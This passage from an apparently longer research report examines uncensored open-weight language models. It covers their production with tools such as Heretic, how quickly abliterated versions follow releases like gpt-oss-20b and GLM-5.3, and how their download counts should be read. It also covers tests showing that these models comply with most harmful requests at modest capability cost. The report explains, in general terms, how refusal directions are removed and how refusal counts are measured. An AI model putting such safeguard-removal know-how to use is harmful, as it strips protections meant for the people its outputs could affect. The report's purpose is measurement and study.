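The increase also looks smaller when copies are included. 10a Labs recorded a peak of 879 to 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026. Lin and colleagues, using a broader definition, counted 872 new models in March 2025. The two studies are not directly comparable, but their counts don't suggest that total uploads nearly quadrupled the way the number of originals did.

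10a Labs also credits Heretic with the growth in the number of producers, but its own figures support this claim less well. Heretic accounts for roughly 820 originals, which about 180 accounts would have made at 4.6 models each. Even if all of those accounts were new, they would be fewer than half of the roughly 415 that joined. Most of the newcomers apparently used another method or did not name theirs. Publicity about Heretic may have attracted some of them, or they may have come for newly released models.

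Heretic was not yet widely known when output first jumped in November. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a post for the AI security company Alice, shows Heretic's stars starting near zero in October 2025, climbing steeply only after February 2026, and passing 15,000 in April. Stars measure attention rather than use, but they suggest that a fairly small group of early users was behind the November rise. The census ended in early March, so it covers little of the period after the program became popular.

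Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with the program by May 2026, according to The Irish Times. The figure is his own and may include compressed copies. But if at least half of those models were originals, producers made more with Heretic between early March and late May than in the whole period 10a Labs covered.

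## How soon after a release do uncensored versions appear?

An uncensored version of a well-known model can appear as soon as two days after the model's release. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, the date of its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model catalogue kept by PromptLayer, a company that makes tools for building AI applications, lists 7 August as the creation date of a Hugging Face repository for a compressed, uncensored copy.

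Uncensored versions of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a much larger model, seem to have taken about as long to appear. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the publication of its weights to 28 August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers released modified versions within days.

Other models go far longer without an uncensored version. In November 2026, Young found no third-party abliterated version of OLMo-2-32B, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had released in March 2025.

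| Model | Official weights | First uncensored version found | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 7 August 2025, when an account created the repository | 2 days | OpenAI; PromptLayer |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | Several modified versions, without exact dates | "Within days" | Cornelißen; Kumari |
| OLMo-2-32B | March 2025 | No third-party abliterated version by November 2026 | Still none after about 20 months | Young, for the missing version |

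### The release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company had trained the model to find security flaws in software, and warned that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting them that the company needed two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

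GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights, came out on 27 August. The full model, with about 753 billion, followed on 28 August under a licence that lets people modify it and pass on the result. The same day, Unsloth, which makes software for training and compressing models, began posting compressed copies of the official model with its refusals intact. By 2 September, people had also made copies in at least four other compressed formats, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

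Kumari's article says that altered versions appeared within days of the "launch", but does not give their number or exact dates. "Launch" must here mean the publication of the weights rather than the announcement, since outside developers could not edit the weights before they were published. The first altered versions therefore probably date from the last days of August or the first days of September. Some may have been versions of Flash, which developers could start editing a day earlier.

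The claim comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), who judged that Zhipu had released the model without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in that judgement. The claim about altered versions is easier to trust because anyone could check it against public uploads. It also fits with what followed in September, when Abliteration.ai opened its service with an altered GLM-5.3 among the models on offer.

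Zhipu's delay postponed the uncensored versions by about two weeks because nobody could start on them sooner. It doesn't appear to have slowed producers down once they had the weights. The security partners had two weeks to look for flaws before everyone else got the model. Cornelißen thinks outsiders cannot judge what else Zhipu achieved in that time.

The measured delay also depends on the starting date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the effects of holding back weights, recommends recording separately when a developer announces a model, when people can use it on the developer's servers, when they can download the weights, and when a particular group of users can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and offered access through its own servers on 16 July 2026, but published the weights 11 days later. An uncensored version that appeared two days after the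 weights would have a delay of 13 days if measured from the announcement.

### What makes the wait shorter or longer

Before producers can edit a new model, they need software that can load it. If its architecture (the arrangement of the calculations it makes with its weights) is new, existing tools may be unable to run, edit or compress the model until someone updates them. An abliteration tool also has to find the right weights to change.

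GLM-5.3 probably caused few such problems. According to Cornelißen, Zhipu built it on the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from later training. Producers whose tools worked on GLM-5.2 would have had little to adapt. Unsloth published compressed copies on the day of release, so at least the compression software was ready.

Within two days of gpt-oss-20b's release, a third party had created a page for a compressed copy of an abliterated version, even though abliterating the model apparently required an extra conversion. OpenAI published most of the model's weights at about 4 bits each. The copy in PromptLayer's catalogue descends from another account's abliterated version, whose name indicates 16-bit weights. That account had probably converted the weights so that its editing software could handle them.

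A model's size affects who can edit it. A hobbyist with a good graphics card can edit a model with 8 billion weights at home, but the full GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes, according to Cornelißen. Finding a good edit takes more computing power, because automated tools try many edits and test the model after each. Young, for example, allowed 100 attempts per model.

Fewer people have the hardware to alter large models, but it takes only one of them to produce the first uncensored version. This may be why altered versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days despite its size. Size probably has more effect on how many versions follow than on how soon the first one appears.

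Popularity matters because producers choose which models to work on. 10a Labs thinks they favour Qwen largely because so many people already use it. The gpt-oss models also had an eager audience because they were OpenAI's first open-weight release in six years, according to VentureBeat. GLM-5.3 had been in the news for two weeks before anyone could download it, which gave producers time to prepare.

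After a producer uploads an uncensored model, most people still have to wait for a compressed copy, because the official compressed copies still refuse. 10a Labs found that some redistributors convert models on request rather than whenever a new one appears. The most prolific redistributor, which made 36% of the compressed copies in the census, has a public request system with roughly 3,000 discussions and has automated part of the work. Such a system can quickly produce a compressed copy of a model in high demand, but a model that nobody requests may never be compressed.

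Even compressed copies of the full GLM-5.3 are too big for ordinary computers. The smallest that Cornelißen lists takes up 217 gigabytes and loses a lot of quality. A 4-bit version takes up 467 gigabytes, which would just fit in the memory of a 512-gigabyte Apple desktop that costs a little over €10,000. An uncensored version compressed the same way would need about as much memory, so someone with a laptop couldn't run it, however soon it appeared.

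A new uncensored model may reach many applications only after someone has put it on Ollama, which lets developers add a model with a single command. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, compared with 14% that mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

### First uploads and first working versions

A repository's creation date on Hugging Face can be earlier than the date its model became usable, because an account can create an empty repository and add the files later, or replace faulty files without changing that date. PromptLayer's date of 7 August for the uncensored gpt-oss-20b is a creation date. The model had 495 likes when PromptLayer listed it, so people evidently found some version of it useful, but it may not have worked on the first day.

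A working version has to produce coherent text and answer most of the requests that the original refused. An edited model can show no obvious damage and still refuse too many of those requests. When Young applied the simplest form of abliteration to Google's Gemma-4-31B, the edited model refused more of his test requests than the original. If a producer had uploaded that model on the day Gemma 4 came out, a keyword search would have counted it as an uncensored version with a lag of zero days.

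A new architecture can weaken an edit even when the software runs without errors. Young points to models that rescale each part's output after the edited weights have produced it. In the earlier toy example, (4, −3) contained no refusal signal because it was at right angles to the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). If the model then doubles the first number, the result, (8, −3), is no longer at right angles to that direction, and some of the removed signal returns. The producer has to notice the problem and adjust the edit for the rescaling, so the first good version can appear days or weeks after the first upload.

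Producers can miss such failures because many testing tools count refusals by searching the start of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot". A model can avoid those phrases and still not help, or it can start to answer and then back out. Young cites a Heretic user who reported that a keyword count found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model that read the answers found more than 33. Nobody had reviewed that report, and the gap may be unusual. In Young's own tests, the keyword count was about right on average, though it was off by a mean of 7 percentage points for individual models.

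The first working uncensored version of GLM-5.3 is harder to date than the first upload, because Kumari does not describe any tests of the versions that outside developers released. Anthropic made its own abliterated copy, which rarely refused, and published its results on 29 September, so a working version was possible within 32 days of the model's release. The first working version probably came sooner, since Anthropic also needed time to test its copy and write up the results.

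### Why the typical lag is unknown

Two fast cases cannot establish how long producers usually take. Both models drew a lot of attention, which gave producers a reason to hurry and gave journalists and researchers a reason to record what happened. Uncensored versions of less prominent models may take months to appear, or may never appear.

A fair estimate would start with a list of releases chosen before anyone knew whether uncensored versions would follow. Researchers would then record when the first uncensored version of each model appeared and test whether it worked. Models without one would have to stay in the results, because leaving them out would make the typical lag look too short. The 10a Labs census contains publication dates for thousands of uncensored models, but it does not compare them with the release dates of the originals. It also misses deleted repositories, so the earliest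 surviving version of a model may not be the first, and the lag would then look too long.

The average age of models when someone uncensors them would not show how soon the first uncensored versions appeared, because later uploads would raise the average. For example, the producer who used Heretic on 72 model families in 79 days probably included some that had been available for months or years, and other people had presumably already uncensored many of them.

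Of the ten models Young studied, only OLMo-2-32B had no third-party uncensored version. The other nine, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, all had one. The long delay for OLMo-2-32B doesn't seem to be due to any technical obstacle. Young edited it with Heretic, the same program he used for the rest. After the same kind of direction-based editing, it refused less than its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, which other people had already abliterated.

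Lack of interest is a more likely explanation. The Allen Institute publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models, which makes them valuable to researchers, but they have never been as popular as Llama or Qwen. Young's search may also have missed an uncensored OLMo version, such as one with an uninformative name or one whose producer removed refusals by further training. Young chose mostly well-known families, so nine out of ten is not a reliable estimate for open-weight models in general.

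Young's study reported that OLMo-2-32B had no abliterated version. One is now available because Young published the edited models he had selected, except those based on Gemma-2-27B.

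## How often are they downloaded, and what do the counts measure?

The most popular uncensored models get hundreds of thousands of downloads a month on Hugging Face, and one got almost 4 million in the 30 days to 23 June 2026. But Hugging Face counts requests for files, so these figures don't measure how many people have a model or use it.

### What Hugging Face counts

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site measures a model's downloads by counting requests for only certain files, usually config.json, a small file that describes the model's layout. If it counted every file, one person fetching a model once could add dozens of downloads, because developers often split a large model's weights into many files. A request counts even if it only retrieves details about the file, such as its size. A program that checks whether its saved copy is up to date can therefore add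 to the count without downloading any weights.

Hugging Face counts GGUF files differently. Each one usually contains a complete model, so a request for any of them counts as a download. Redistributors often offer the same model at several levels of compression, and someone who copies a whole repository with ten GGUF files adds ten downloads. Hugging Face says most people take only one file. This counting rule applies to more than half of the repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*.

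The download count that Hugging Face shows beside a model covers the previous 30 days, so it can fall as interest fades. Hugging Face also provides an all-time total, which should only rise, but in June 2026 a forum user reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that several of these totals were falling. The total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from about 6.7 million to 6.0 million in five days. Hugging Face staff replied that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

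### Why a download is not a user

Hugging Face tries to count each dataset user once by treating everything one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Its rules for counting model downloads don't include this step.

Computers usually keep a model after downloading it, but Sokhansanj points out that a new device or newly rented cloud server has to download it again. A developer whose test system starts from a blank server 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads in a month. Hugging Face's own systems have also raised the counts. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak asked why a private model they had never run showed 11 downloads. A staff member confirmed that Hugging Face's hosted service added to the count when it loaded a model.

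Automated traffic may be growing. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, names coding agents as an emerging source of visits to the hub. Some counts are hard to believe. In *758 Million downloads in a month, Huggingface download counter issue?*, the user llama-anon questioned the counter after it showed that monthly total for a single model.

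Other gaps make the counts too low. A repository without a config.json or other recognised file can show zero downloads even when people have downloaded its weights, according to a reply in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* Sokhansanj could not obtain a download count for 837 of the 8,608 repositories he studied.

Hugging Face also cannot count copies that people pass to one another or download from other hubs. Sokhansanj considers ModelScope, GitHub and the model-sharing site Civitai far less widely used than Hugging Face. Ollama may account for more of the missing downloads, since the instructions for many applications that use uncensored models mention it. A company that hosts an uncensored model might download it once and then serve thousands of customers.

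### Popular uncensored models and their originals

On 16 June 2026, Hugging Face listed 437,000 downloads for an uncensored version of Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. Five days earlier, the collection page for Google's *Gemma 4* showed 5,699,237 for the official model, so the uncensored version had about 7.7% as many. Each count covers 30 days, and the two periods overlap by 25. The official count was also similar in late July, at 5.65 million, so the difference in dates should matter little.

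The ratio does not mean that about one Gemma user in 14 chose the uncensored version. Businesses probably build more automated systems on the official model, which those systems may download repeatedly. The ratio also leaves out every other uncensored version of Gemma 4 E4B, as well as compressed copies of the official model. If the uncensored repository holds GGUF files, Hugging Face counted the two models' downloads under different rules.

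Likes are a useful check on download counts, because someone normally has to click a button to add one. The uncensored version had 789 likes and the official model 1,233, a ratio of 64%, compared with 7.7% for downloads. People who seek out uncensored models may be more likely to like them, but so wide a gap suggests that automated traffic makes up a larger share of the official model's downloads than of the uncensored version's.

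An abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had about 216,000 downloads in mid-2026. The only available figure for the official model, 3.4 million a month in late April, comes from *Qwen3.5-27B*, a catalogue page by the software company Mixpeek. The abliterated version's downloads would then be 6.4% of the official model's, close to the ratio for Gemma. But the dates differ, and the 216,000 may be an all-time total, in which case the monthly ratio would be lower.

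An uncensored version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a later Alibaba model, was downloaded far more often. Hugging Face listed it at 2.39 million downloads on 12 June and 3.96 million on 23 June. On 28 July, Alibaba's Qwen page showed 6.45 million for the official model and 7.65 million for an official lower-precision copy. The uncensored version's 23 June count was 61% of the official model's 28 July count, and 28% of the two official counts combined.

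| Original model | Uncensored version | Official model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 437,000 (16 June 2026) | 5.70 million (11 June 2026) | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | About 216,000 (mid-2026, period unclear) | 3.4 million (26 April 2026) | 6.4%, if both are monthly |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 569,000 (23 June 2026) | 5.33 million (28 July 2026) | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.96 million (23 June 2026) | 6.45 million (28 July 2026) | 61% |

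The jump in the last model's count deserves some suspicion. For a 30-day count to rise by 1.57 million in 11 days, the model must have been downloaded at least that many times in those 11 days, or about 143,000 times a day. The average over the 30 days to 12 June had been about 80,000 a day. Likes rose from roughly 1,720 to 2,150, or 39 a day, only a little faster than the average of about 31 a day since mid-April, when the producer last updated the model. Interest was evidently growing, but a few automated systems could have caused much of the jump in downloads.

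These models are also unusually popular. Two other uncensored models on the June listings had 61,900 and 5,070 downloads. The second had been updated only a week earlier, however, and may have been new.

### Downloads of all uncensored models

The broadest total, from Sokhansanj, is 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models up to 9 September 2025. That is an average of about 5,500 for each of the thousands of repositories with a download count. A single official model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

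*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) recorded 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Sokhansanj's figure would be about 2% of that total. The comparison is rough, because the paper covered less than half of the models on the hub and may have counted downloads differently. The share would probably be larger among models that generate text, which received 17.6% of downloads in the sample Friedman analysed in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. Much of the rest went to models that help software search and rank documents.

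The total must have grown a great deal since then. One uncensored Qwen3.6 model was downloaded 3.96 million times in 30 days, equal to 9% of all the downloads Sokhansanj had tracked up to the previous September. Some of that growth may come from automated downloads, but it is impossible to tell how much from the public figures.

In his April 2026 post for Alice, Orr wrote more loosely that thousands of altered models had received "millions of downloads". He explained how Alice tested models for refusals but gave no method for counting downloads. Alice sells protection against dangerous AI, so it has an interest in a large number, but this one is plausible and even modest, since Sokhansanj had already found 43.1 million. According to the post's headline, "millions" download these models, which sounds like millions of people, but neither Alice nor Sokhansanj has evidence for that.

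### A few accounts supply most downloads

Sokhansanj found that five of the 1,303 accounts in his data received 60.6% of the downloads. The top ten received 76.8% and the top 20 received 85.8%. His abstract attributes "over 60%" to the top 5% of providers, which appears to be a mistake, because the top 5% would be 65 accounts and their share would have to be at least 85.8%.

These shares are by account, so they don't show that a few models dominate. The account with the most repositories had 1,593 of them and over 9.2 million downloads, 21.5% of the total. It averaged about 5,800 downloads per repository, close to the average for the whole collection, so it ranks high because it has so many repositories. The top 20 accounts as a group, though, averaged roughly 8,000 downloads per repository, compared with 1,500 for everyone else.

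An account's downloads also don't show whose modifications people prefer. A redistributor's total includes models from many producers, and people may choose its files because they are easy to run. Older accounts also have an advantage because all-time totals include downloads from years ago, and one of the top 20 accounts had recently become less active.

Downloads are also concentrated across Hugging Face as a whole, where The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. That figure covers repositories rather than suppliers, so it cannot show whether uncensored models are more or less concentrated than others, but having a few popular suppliers is not unusual on the hub.

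It is less clear whether people prefer full-size or compressed files. Sokhansanj reports that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of tracked downloads. Their true share of downloads could be much higher, because his other figures cast doubt on this one. He attributes 2.76 million downloads to all GGUF repositories, while the largest account, apparently a redistributor, had more than three times that number by itself. He also inferred compression from names and tags, and excluded about a third of the repositories because their labels were unclear or missing.

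### Demand and intent

Even with these flaws, the counts are good evidence of substantial demand. Redistributors and researchers also download uncensored models, but there are too few of them to explain the totals. If redistributors downloaded an original once for each of the 8,164 compressed copies that 10a Labs found, they would account for only about 8,000 of the 43.1 million downloads. Most of the rest must come from people who wanted to try a model or from systems set up to use one.

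The number of people could still be far smaller than the number of downloads. Daily records would help, because a single automated system might produce sudden jumps or a constant number of requests every day. Hugging Face sells such records through its *Publisher Analytics*, but only to organisations tracking their own repositories. Outside researchers have to save the public figures every day and hope that Hugging Face does not revise them.

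Downloads are also a poor measure of how much people use a model. Someone who runs it all day for a year may be counted only once, the same as someone who deletes it after five minutes.

Download counts don't show what people intend to do with a model, because a novelist, a security tester and a fraudster all make the same request for the same file. Choosing an uncensored model doesn't show that someone wants help with something harmful either, since refusal training also makes models decline innocent requests. A rise in downloads could come from more crime, more fiction writing or more test servers.

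## Do uncensored models comply, and what do they lose?

Uncensored models answer most harmful requests, though few answer all of them. Sokhansanj tested 20 from Hugging Face and found that they complied with 80.0% of harmful requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five ordinary models. Removing refusals usually has little effect on a model's general ability, but some models get noticeably worse at arithmetic, coding or telling facts from popular myths. There is less evidence about the quality of uncensored models' answers to harmful requests.

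### Testing 20 uncensored models

Sokhansanj could not test all 8,608 repositories in his collection, so he used a script to pick large, recent models that could still run on high-end consumer hardware. He gave each model the same 50 requests, which DeepSeek's R1 model had drafted and he had edited by hand. He avoided well-known sets of test requests because producers may have used them to remove refusals, which could make a model comply more readily with those requests than with new ones.

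Some requests covered fraud, drugs, hacking, racial and sexual stereotypes, and false claims about history and medicine. Others asked for things that European or Chinese rules restrict, such as manipulative app designs or political posts. Many people outside China would see nothing wrong with some of the political requests, and even unmodified Chinese models often answered them. The compliance rate therefore reflects much more than help with dangerous activities.

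GPT-5 sorted the answers into six categories. If a model explained why the request was wrong, or answered a safer question instead, that counted as a refusal. Gibberish counted as non-compliance. A few vague sentences with no real guidance counted as partial compliance. The compliance rate includes both partial and full compliance, so some of the answers behind the 80.0% figure were too vague to be useful.

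The uncensored models' compliance rates had a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, so a rate of 70% or 90% was not unusual. The most compliant one answered nearly every request. Among the ordinary models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B complied with 39% of the requests even though nobody had removed its refusals, while the other four averaged about 14%.

One of the largest increases in compliance was on requests for harmful instructions, including material for scams. Ordinary models complied with almost none of these requests, while uncensored models complied with more than 75%. Compliance rose least on requests for biased or stereotyped content. Sokhansanj suggests that producers care less about removing those refusals. Another possible explanation is that some models respond by disputing the stereotype, which they could still do after losing their refusals.

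Sokhansanj also compared requests tied to different countries' rules. Uncensored models built on DeepSeek's complied with 80% of the requests based on European rules, 74% of those based on Chinese rules and 50% of the general ones. He takes this as a sign of uneven safety training, but only two of the 20 models were built on DeepSeek's, so the evidence is weak.

The 20 models he tested differ from the collection in ways that could affect the average. The smallest had 14 billion weights, while the most common size in the collection was about 8 billion. Ten have "Qwen" in their names and only three have "Llama", although Llama models made up about half of the collection. Llama derivatives were among the least compliant models tested, so a sample with more of them might have had a lower average. But the gap between 80% and 19% is too wide for these differences to explain fully.

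### Why an earlier version reported 74.1%

Some accounts of this research cite compliance rates of 74.1% for uncensored models and 18.8% for ordinary ones. Those figures come from the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which Sokhansanj posted in September 2025, a month before the peer-reviewed version appeared. Both versions cover the same 20 uncensored models.

The difference is most likely due to a change in the model used to judge the answers. The preprint used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight model, to decide whether each answer complied. For the published version, Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers himself and compared five possible judges' labels with his own. GPT-5's compliance labels matched his 99.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the original judge and 68.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

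The 20 models answered 50 requests each, so the rise from 74.1% to 80.0% amounts to about 59 of 1,000 answers. At 89.0% agreement, the original judge would have mislabelled about 110. If it mislabelled compliance as refusal more often than the reverse, the change of judge could account for the whole difference. Sokhansanj may also have changed some of the requests, since a group based on Russian rules appears in the preprint but not in the published version.

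The published figure is the better one to use because Sokhansanj checked its judge, GPT-5, against human labels. But he did all the labelling himself, so the 99.7% measures how closely GPT-5 matched his judgment. Another reader might have drawn the line between a vague answer and a refusal elsewhere.

### Size and compliance

In Sokhansanj's test, larger models were no more or less likely to comply. The sixth most compliant model had about 14 billion weights and was more compliant than many models two or three times its size. Compression didn't prevent compliance either, since the second most compliant model stored its weights at about 5 bits each.

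Sokhansanj thinks the way a producer removes refusals matters more than the size of the model. The most compliant model in the test was a merge, and one of its parents, which was also tested, refused more often. Several of the other most compliant models had been abliterated and then trained further. In his 2026 study, Young cites separate evidence from 24 open-weight models, all edited the same way, that results also depended on the particular model rather than its size.

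Twenty models are too few to rule out a modest effect of size, especially when they also differ in family and in how producers altered them. The test also leaves out the small models that people most often uncensor. It does show that a model with 14 billion weights can lose its refusals about as thoroughly as one with 70 billion.

### How researchers count refusals

The quickest way to count refusals is by keyword search. Heretic looks for 33 words and phrases in the first 100 tokens of an answer (a token is a word or part of a word). Speed matters because Heretic scores every edit it tries, which in Young's 2026 study meant checking 10,000 answers for each combination of model and method. A language model is slower but can take the meaning of the answers into account.

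Keyword searches for refusals can misjudge whether a model has complied. A model asked for a letter that would trick pensioners out of their savings might instead explain how to recognise such letters. A search could miss this refusal because the reply contains none of the usual phrases. Another model might warn that fraud is illegal and then write the letter, which a search that includes the word "illegal" would count as a refusal. A badly damaged model can also look fully uncensored, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases.

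The method used to count refusals can greatly change how compliant a model appears. In the unreviewed report by a Heretic user mentioned earlier, a keyword search found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model found more than 33. The model's producer could cite the keyword count to advertise it as almost free of refusals, even though it refuses about one request in three by the language model's count.

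The two counts also give different estimates of how well the edit worked. If the original model refused 80 of those requests, the edit removed about 95% of the refusals by the keyword count but less than 60% by the language model's count. The first figure would be well above the average in Sokhansanj's test and the second well below it.

Keyword searches can also overcount refusals. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) examined 900 answers that six abliterated models gave to harmful requests. It compared a keyword search with a small language model trained to distinguish refusals from disclaimers, meaning warnings attached to an answer. The keyword search classified 72.2% of the answers as non-refusals, while the language model classified 95.7% that way.

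His percentages imply that the keyword search flagged about 250 answers as refusals. The language model flagged only 28 of those, plus another 11 that the search had missed. Most of the answers they classified differently contained disclaimers. For an abliterated version of Qwen2.5-7B, the keyword search flagged half the answers as refusals and the language model flagged none.

Young then dropped general words such as "illegal" and "unethical" from the search. The share of answers not counted as refusals rose to 96.8%, close to the language model's 95.7%. But the shorter list caught only 11 of the 39 refusals the language model had found. The totals were close because the search also wrongly flagged some other answers, which offset most of the refusals it missed.

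Errors that cancelled out also help explain why keyword counts in Young's 2026 study were about right on average but wrong for many individual models. The study used WildGuard, a language model trained to identify refusals and harmful answers, as its judge. But when Young searched whole answers instead of the first 100 tokens, the keyword search's refusal rate for his edited models was 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard's, largely because warnings tend to appear late in long answers. For eight abliterated models that other people had published, the keyword search found refusals in 22.9% of answers and WildGuard in 6.4%.

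Language models make mistakes as judges too. Young cites a study that compared several scoring methods with human labels, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Keyword matching reached 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and language models trained for the task about 0.81. In another study he cites, a person who checked answers by hand found that a language model had counted too many answers with disclaimers as refusals. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models, so its 6.4% figure is less certain than it looks.

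Refusal rates from different sources are therefore hard to compare. Venice reports a rate of 2.2% for its edition of Mistral Small, while Sokhansanj's models didn't comply with roughly 20% of requests, but differences in the requests and scoring may account for much of the gap. Comparisons are safer when the same judge reads answers to the same requests, as in Sokhansanj's test of ordinary and uncensored models.

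### What removing refusals does to a model's abilities

Sokhansanj concludes that people can remove refusals without giving up capability. His evidence is that only 0.6% of the uncensored models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense. These figures show that the models still worked, but not that they were as capable as before. A model that writes fluently but makes arithmetic mistakes would pass this check, so measuring any loss requires questions with known answers.

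Young's 2025 comparison provides such a test for three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. He edited each with Heretic and with two simpler tools that make a single edit instead of searching for the best one. He then gave the original and edited models three standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation.

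Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag hardly changed, falling by at most about 1.6 percentage points. Scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, changed more.

| Model | Original | After Heretic | After the two simpler tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% and 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% and 48.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% and 70.5% |

Yi-1.5-9B's 18.8-point fall is far larger than the margin of error of about 2.5 points for each score. Most of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance. Heretic's average loss in mathematics was 7.8 points across the three models, but 2.3 without Yi.

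A mathematics problem takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the final answer, so a small change to the model may do more harm there than in a multiple-choice test. Young also suggests that the parts of a model involved in refusal and mathematics may overlap. The results for Yi count against an unavoidable overlap, because the two simpler tools edited the same model without hurting its mathematics. Heretic may have made a clumsier edit in that case. But Young did not report how many refusals the simpler tools removed from these models, and they may have done less damage because they removed fewer.

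A widely used abliterated model can also do worse on some tests and not others. The abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads scores 83.8% on MMLU, compared with 84.4% for the original. Its score fell by 1.4 points in the humanities and 0.6 in science and mathematics, but rose by 0.5 in miscellaneous subjects. Differences this small may be noise.

The same model did clearly worse on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions on which Arditi and colleagues had also seen losses. It chose the correct answer on 34.5% of questions, down from 40.3%. A second score, based on the total probability the model gives to all the correct answers, fell from 58.3% to 51.4%. The edit may have made the model more likely to agree with popular beliefs, or it may have disturbed something the model uses both to refuse requests and to reject false claims. The producer calls the method a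 crude proof of concept, so a more careful edit might do less harm.

Young's 2026 study covers more models and adds tests of coding and following instructions. Across 42 edited models, the average change on five tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Some losses on individual tests were larger. For example, one edited version of OLMo-2-32B scored 13.2 points lower than the original on a coding test.

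The worst damage came from an attempt to remove refusals more thoroughly. Young adjusted one form of abliteration to account for the rescaling, described earlier, that some newer models apply to the output of their parts. The adjustment lowered Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate on harmful requests by a further 19.9 points. But the resulting model scored 53 points lower than the original on HumanEval, a coding test, and 21.4 points lower on average across all five tests.

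Heretic's own check did not detect this. The program estimates damage by comparing the probabilities that the original and edited models give to each possible first token of their answers to harmless requests. The resulting number, called the KL divergence, is zero when the probabilities are identical. If the original model began half its answers with "Here" and half with "The", and the edited model began 90% with "Here" and 10% with "The", the divergence would be about 0.51. Young accepted only edits with a divergence of 0.1 or less, and the damaged Gemma model was within that limit.

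A model can start an answer normally and go wrong later, so the first token is weak evidence about the rest. Among 56 edited models, Young found almost no correlation between this first-token measure and the change in ability. A measure based on whole answers did better, as models that differed more from their originals tended to lose more ability. A producer who relies only on the program's two quick scores could therefore publish a model that refuses more than expected, or one that can no longer write working code.

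More thorough removal of refusals does not always lower scores that much. Young tested eight abliterated models by other producers. Four of them refused less than the best version he had made from the same original, and their average scores changed by no more than about a point. One of the four, based on Qwen3.8-27B, refused only 1.4% of harmful requests.

Users also benefit from these edits when their requests are harmless. Young gave his models 350 harmless requests, many from collections designed to identify models that refuse too readily. Of the 42 edited models, 41 refused significantly fewer of these than their originals did. The exception was the failed edit of Gemma-4-31B described earlier.

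### Compliance and competence

Tests such as MMLU and GSM8K use harmless questions, so they can show whether an edit damaged abilities that people could already use, but not how well the model performs tasks it used to refuse. Comparing the edited model with its original on those tasks is difficult because the original gives few answers.

A model may also give a harmless answer without refusing. In Young's 2026 study, a second language model checked the answers that WildGuard had not labelled as refusals and judged 75.1% of them harmful. At that rate, an edited model that refused 20 of 100 harmful requests would give harmful answers to about 60 of the other 80. The true share could be higher, because Young stopped each answer at 512 tokens. About two-thirds of the answers that were not refusals reached that limit, and some might have become harmful later. However, an answer judged harmful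 could still contain mistakes that made it useless.

Young cites two studies that looked at performance as well as compliance. In the first, researchers removed one direction from a model's internal activity. Its rate of unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The security score may have changed little because the model lacked the skills to do better, or because it had rarely refused that task in the first place.

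The second study tested abliterated coding models. They complied with requests to insert security flaws into software, but their success rate depended on their size, since a small model can comply with a difficult request and still fail at the task. This is compatible with Sokhansanj's finding that size did not predict compliance, because he measured whether models went along with a request and this study measured whether they could carry it out.

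Most uncensored models are small, but their size limits them less on simple tasks. A persuasive scam message, for example, requires little more than fluent writing, which small models do well. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in well-defended software is much harder, and the evidence on that comes mostly from larger models, such as the GLM-5.3 that Anthropic abliterated and tested.
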